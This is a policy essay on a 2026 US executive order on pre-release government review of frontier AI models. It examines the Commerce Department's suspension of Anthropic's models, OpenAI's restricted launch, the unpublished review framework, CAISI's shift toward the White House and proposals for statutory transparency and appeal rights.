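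Much of the executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is about defending computer networks. Under Section 3, which deals with AI models, officials must build a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold on it. A model that reaches the threshold is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone grow a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

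Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer can use it to ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but Trump rejected it because he feared it would stifle innovation, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

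Those 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the public may get the model much later. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long partners may have exclusive access to a model. Suppose a developer finishes a covered model on 1 September. The government could have it until 1 October, and a few banks and power companies could then use it, but the order sets no date by which anyone else must get access.

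The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer covers only what Section 3 authorises, and Section 5 preserves every power that other laws give to federal agencies. Under Section 5, the order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer couldn't use it to sue officials who kept a model for 40 days. According to Just Security, the president gave up little by disclaiming a licence, because he would have needed a statute to create a mandatory system and the order cites none.

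The Congressional Research Service noted in July that a voluntary scheme would leave gaps if major developers declined to join. Within ten days of the order, developers had reason to think declining might be risky.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's releases

Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The letter, quoted in Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), ordered the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 "by any foreign national", including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that sued for the government's records. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

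In a statement reproduced in Daring Fireball's *U.S. Government Directs Anthropic to Shut Down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The Brennan Center reported that another company had apparently warned officials about a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws.

Legally, the letter did impose a licence requirement. According to a Harvard Law Review blog essay, it was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department uses under the export rules to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Those rules were written for goods and technical data, and lawyers haven't settled whether a company exports anything when a person abroad types a question into its model and gets an answer. Rozenshtein thought the department's legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear.

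Commerce first let an undisclosed group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls completely on 30 June, and both models were available again by the next day. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that the shutdown hurt people using the models to defend networks. Transformer's opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the shutdown did not improve safety. They may be right about the harm, but neither could weigh it against the danger the government claimed, because the government never published its evidence.

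OpenAI's case involved no public order. On 26 June the company announced GPT-5.6 and said that, at the government's request, it was starting with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes all three statements.

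Anthropic's customers lost access to the models for about 18 days, and OpenAI waited about 12 days for approval. Both delays were shorter than the 30 days in the order, although neither company could have known that when its delay began.

### A framework the public can't read

Officials finished the voluntary framework at the end of July, but the White House decided not to publish it. An unnamed official told Axios that the fact that documents are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

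The public knows the framework's contents only through unnamed people whom the White House had briefed. Protect Democracy's filing collects their accounts from Axios. By their accounts, the framework covers only closed models whose abilities could threaten national security, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, a log would record who used it, and the company's own employees would have restricted access.

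If that last detail is right, the framework goes well beyond the order, which covers only government access. It would also be one of the few rules anywhere on how a developer may use its own unreleased model. For a company whose engineers rely on their newest model to write code, a month without it might be a bigger setback than a late launch. Yet legislators who want to regulate internal use can't read the rule or find out how it has worked.

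Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework and related records on 7 August and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) gives the group's reasons, including that the administration had retaliated against AI companies before. A week later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right also asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

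The government produced 132 pages in mid-September, but these revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The two sides then agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the administration still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

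The refusal came with an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes in detail. There are 30 records, 60 pages in all:

- A seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", has the date 31 July.
- A draft executive order from 24 May is the record the government cites on its legal authority for the framework.
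- The other 28 are mostly emails to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September. They identify the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release.

These emails are better evidence than anything the unnamed sources told reporters, because they contain the government's own description. By 25 June, officials were telling companies which customers had clearance. That was the day before OpenAI's limited launch and five weeks before officials finished the framework. The government took the customers' names from confidential lists that companies had submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director.

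The government also claims that releasing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security". The exemption it relies on protects properly classified information, but the official who spoke to Axios in August implied that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it later, or may have classified only some passages. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the claim by 6 November.

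Some of this secrecy is reasonable. Publishing the benchmark would spoil it, and companies have good commercial reasons to keep customer lists private. It is harder to see why the public shouldn't know who makes the final decision, how long reviews have taken on average, or what a developer can do if it disagrees.

### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that the administration's actions together amount to a licensing system for frontier models. Under such a system, a company needs permission before it acts and faces a penalty for going ahead without it. Officials showed in June that they could take a model off the market. OpenAI then agreed to a limited launch and waited for approval to expand it. The think tank sees the administration's treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer.

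People with different politics have reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order, and its essay *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The essay's main complaint was that nobody, including the officials who gave approval, knew what a company had to do to get it. Conner (2026) wrote a third version of the argument for the legal publication Lawfare. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, he asked which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces should be counted as one person's view.

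The administration describes its scheme as voluntary collaboration with industry. It can point to the disclaimer in the order and to the separate export law used to restrict Anthropic. The companies may also have had their own reasons to cooperate. OpenAI wants compulsory government testing. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Dario Amodei had called for mandatory third-party tests two days before Anthropic received its letter. A developer that learns of a dangerous flaw from the NSA might well delay a launch without being threatened. Altman's "bad news" shows that OpenAI would rather have launched openly, but not that it was afraid to refuse.

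Anthropic's history with the government makes fear plausible. In February the Defense Department labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms barring the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center. Allies of the administration denied that this dispute was connected to the June letter, and no public evidence shows that it was.

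Whether the scheme is voluntary or amounts to licensing depends on what would happen to a developer that refused to go along with it, and none has publicly refused. It would be fair to call the scheme voluntary if a company could release a covered model over officials' objections without consequence, but not if the Commerce Department promptly sent another letter. For now, "licensing" seems the closer description for the leading developers of closed models, though not for developers of open models if the unnamed sources are right that the framework excludes them.

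An ordinary licensing system also protects applicants by giving them published criteria, a deadline for officials, a written decision and a right of appeal. American developers have had to wait for officials without any of these safeguards. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned its clients in June that they might not know in advance whether a model met the classified threshold, and that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become an expected standard. A company would then find it difficult to leave the scheme even if the president made no threats.

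### CAISI and the White House

CAISI became less visible, though it already tested models, had published results and might have supplied some of the missing openness. In April the Commerce Department hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since run the centre as acting director, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

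By August, Congress was asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, so it is unclear who decided to stop publication, or why.

The claims about who supervises CAISI come from anonymous officials. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying The Information, cites a White House official as saying that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A senior Commerce official added that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the two men about six months earlier to co-manage the centre. The separate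 accounts broadly agree, so some shift in control is likely, but the formal arrangement remains unclear.

The White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, which is plausible because the order spread the work over several agencies and gave Commerce only a consulting role. Some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring the small centre more prominence and money. Others feared that officials would alter or soften its findings to suit the technology industry.

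No evidence has emerged that anyone has altered a finding. But when CAISI published its results, outside researchers could check them and notice changes in tone. Without publication, they would probably never learn of any changes.

Cairncross's office holds the customer lists from which the trusted partners come, made the request that kept new models from UK AISI in September, and wrote the letter refusing to release the framework. If he also supervises CAISI's leaders, a tester who thinks a review was too hasty or a restriction unnecessary would have to raise that with the official responsible for it.

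### The NSA's two jobs

The order's central decision has a similar problem. The NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models reach it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch mistakes. A classified test can be wrong in all the ways a public one can. For example, if the NSA's testers set the token budget too low, a dangerous model could fall below the threshold, and no outside researcher could point out the error.

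The federation wants the Defense Department to appoint outside assessors from the federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP.

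The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which sponsors several of these centres, so assessors from those centres would be checking a decision made by part of their own sponsor. They would still be more likely to find a technical mistake than the officials who made it. Congress could strengthen their position by having them report disagreements directly to its intelligence committees, which can read classified material. The extra check would use up some of the 30 days, though the federation considers this manageable.

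The federation also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A hospital network or electricity company could then see whether it qualified and ask why if officials turned it down. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical abuse in which a government secretly gives one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other. Under the present arrangements, the excluded party might never know. Publishing the criteria would reveal neither the benchmark nor any company's customers, so the government would find it hard to object on security grounds.

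### What a statute would have changed

The phrase "licensing without a statute" fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's, because the June letter rested on a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual duty to consult the public and from ordinary court review. A statute can therefore give officials a great deal of power over companies with little restraint on how they use it. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Rozenshtein's main concern was that the United States had enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it.

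A law written for AI could have required the government to give its reasons. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would require the government to justify a suspension at a hearing. But the Act would allow a first suspension of up to 45 days, much longer than Anthropic's models were unavailable. Anthropic might not have got its models back any sooner under such a law, but it would have had a stronger claim to be told what was wrong. Its engineers might then have been able to fix the flaw instead of switching off both models.

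A right to go to court would have helped less. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech sued the government over the restrictions, and the Commerce Department lifted them a week later. Most courts can't decide a technical case that quickly. For short suspensions, a duty to give specific reasons at the time is probably worth more than a right to challenge the suspension months later.

New limits would also have to cover older powers such as export controls. If Congress required a hearing only before a safety suspension, officials in a hurry could avoid it by sending another export letter. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override to apply whichever legal power an administration uses. It accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model temporarily and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

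Requests like the one to OpenAI are harder to control, because a company that agrees has no order to appeal. Congress could require officials to record every request to delay or limit a release and to publish the list after, say, 90 days, with security details removed. The list would show how often officials applied pressure and to whom, though it wouldn't prevent them from doing so. Without it, the public depends on companies to disclose such requests, as OpenAI did.

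Most proposals for disclosure standards cover what developers should tell the government, but in this case the developers were more open than the officials. Anthropic announced the June letter the day it arrived, and OpenAI announced the request along with its model. A law that only required companies to report more would give more information to officials who have so far published very little of it. The law could instead require the government to publish its review procedure, the number of models it has examined, how long each review took and what the company changed as a result. The Brennan Center suggests Congress could go further and create an independent testing authority, which would make it harder for a White House office to supervise the testers informally.

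### The limits of the American case

The American case does not show that voluntary testing turns into licensing everywhere, because the US government has unusual leverage. Most of the leading developers are American, want government contracts and must obey American export law. Britain and Singapore lack that leverage. When UK AISI asks to test a model, an American developer can refuse without much fear of how the British government will respond, as the institute discovered in September. Testing there is more voluntary than in the United States, but it also obtains less from developers.

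Six months under one administration also cannot show what a different one would do with the same powers. Anthropic had already fallen out with the government, and its models' hacking ability had alarmed people for good reason. A compulsory scheme run by the same officials might have been just as secretive. The European Commission's handling of a model it considers dangerous would be a better comparison, because the Commission has a statutory power to restrict such a model and would have to defend its decision in court.

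The June letter did affect other countries, because it applied to users abroad. A hospital in Lyon using Fable 5 to find flaws in its software would have lost the model overnight, and no French or European disclosure rule could have prevented that.
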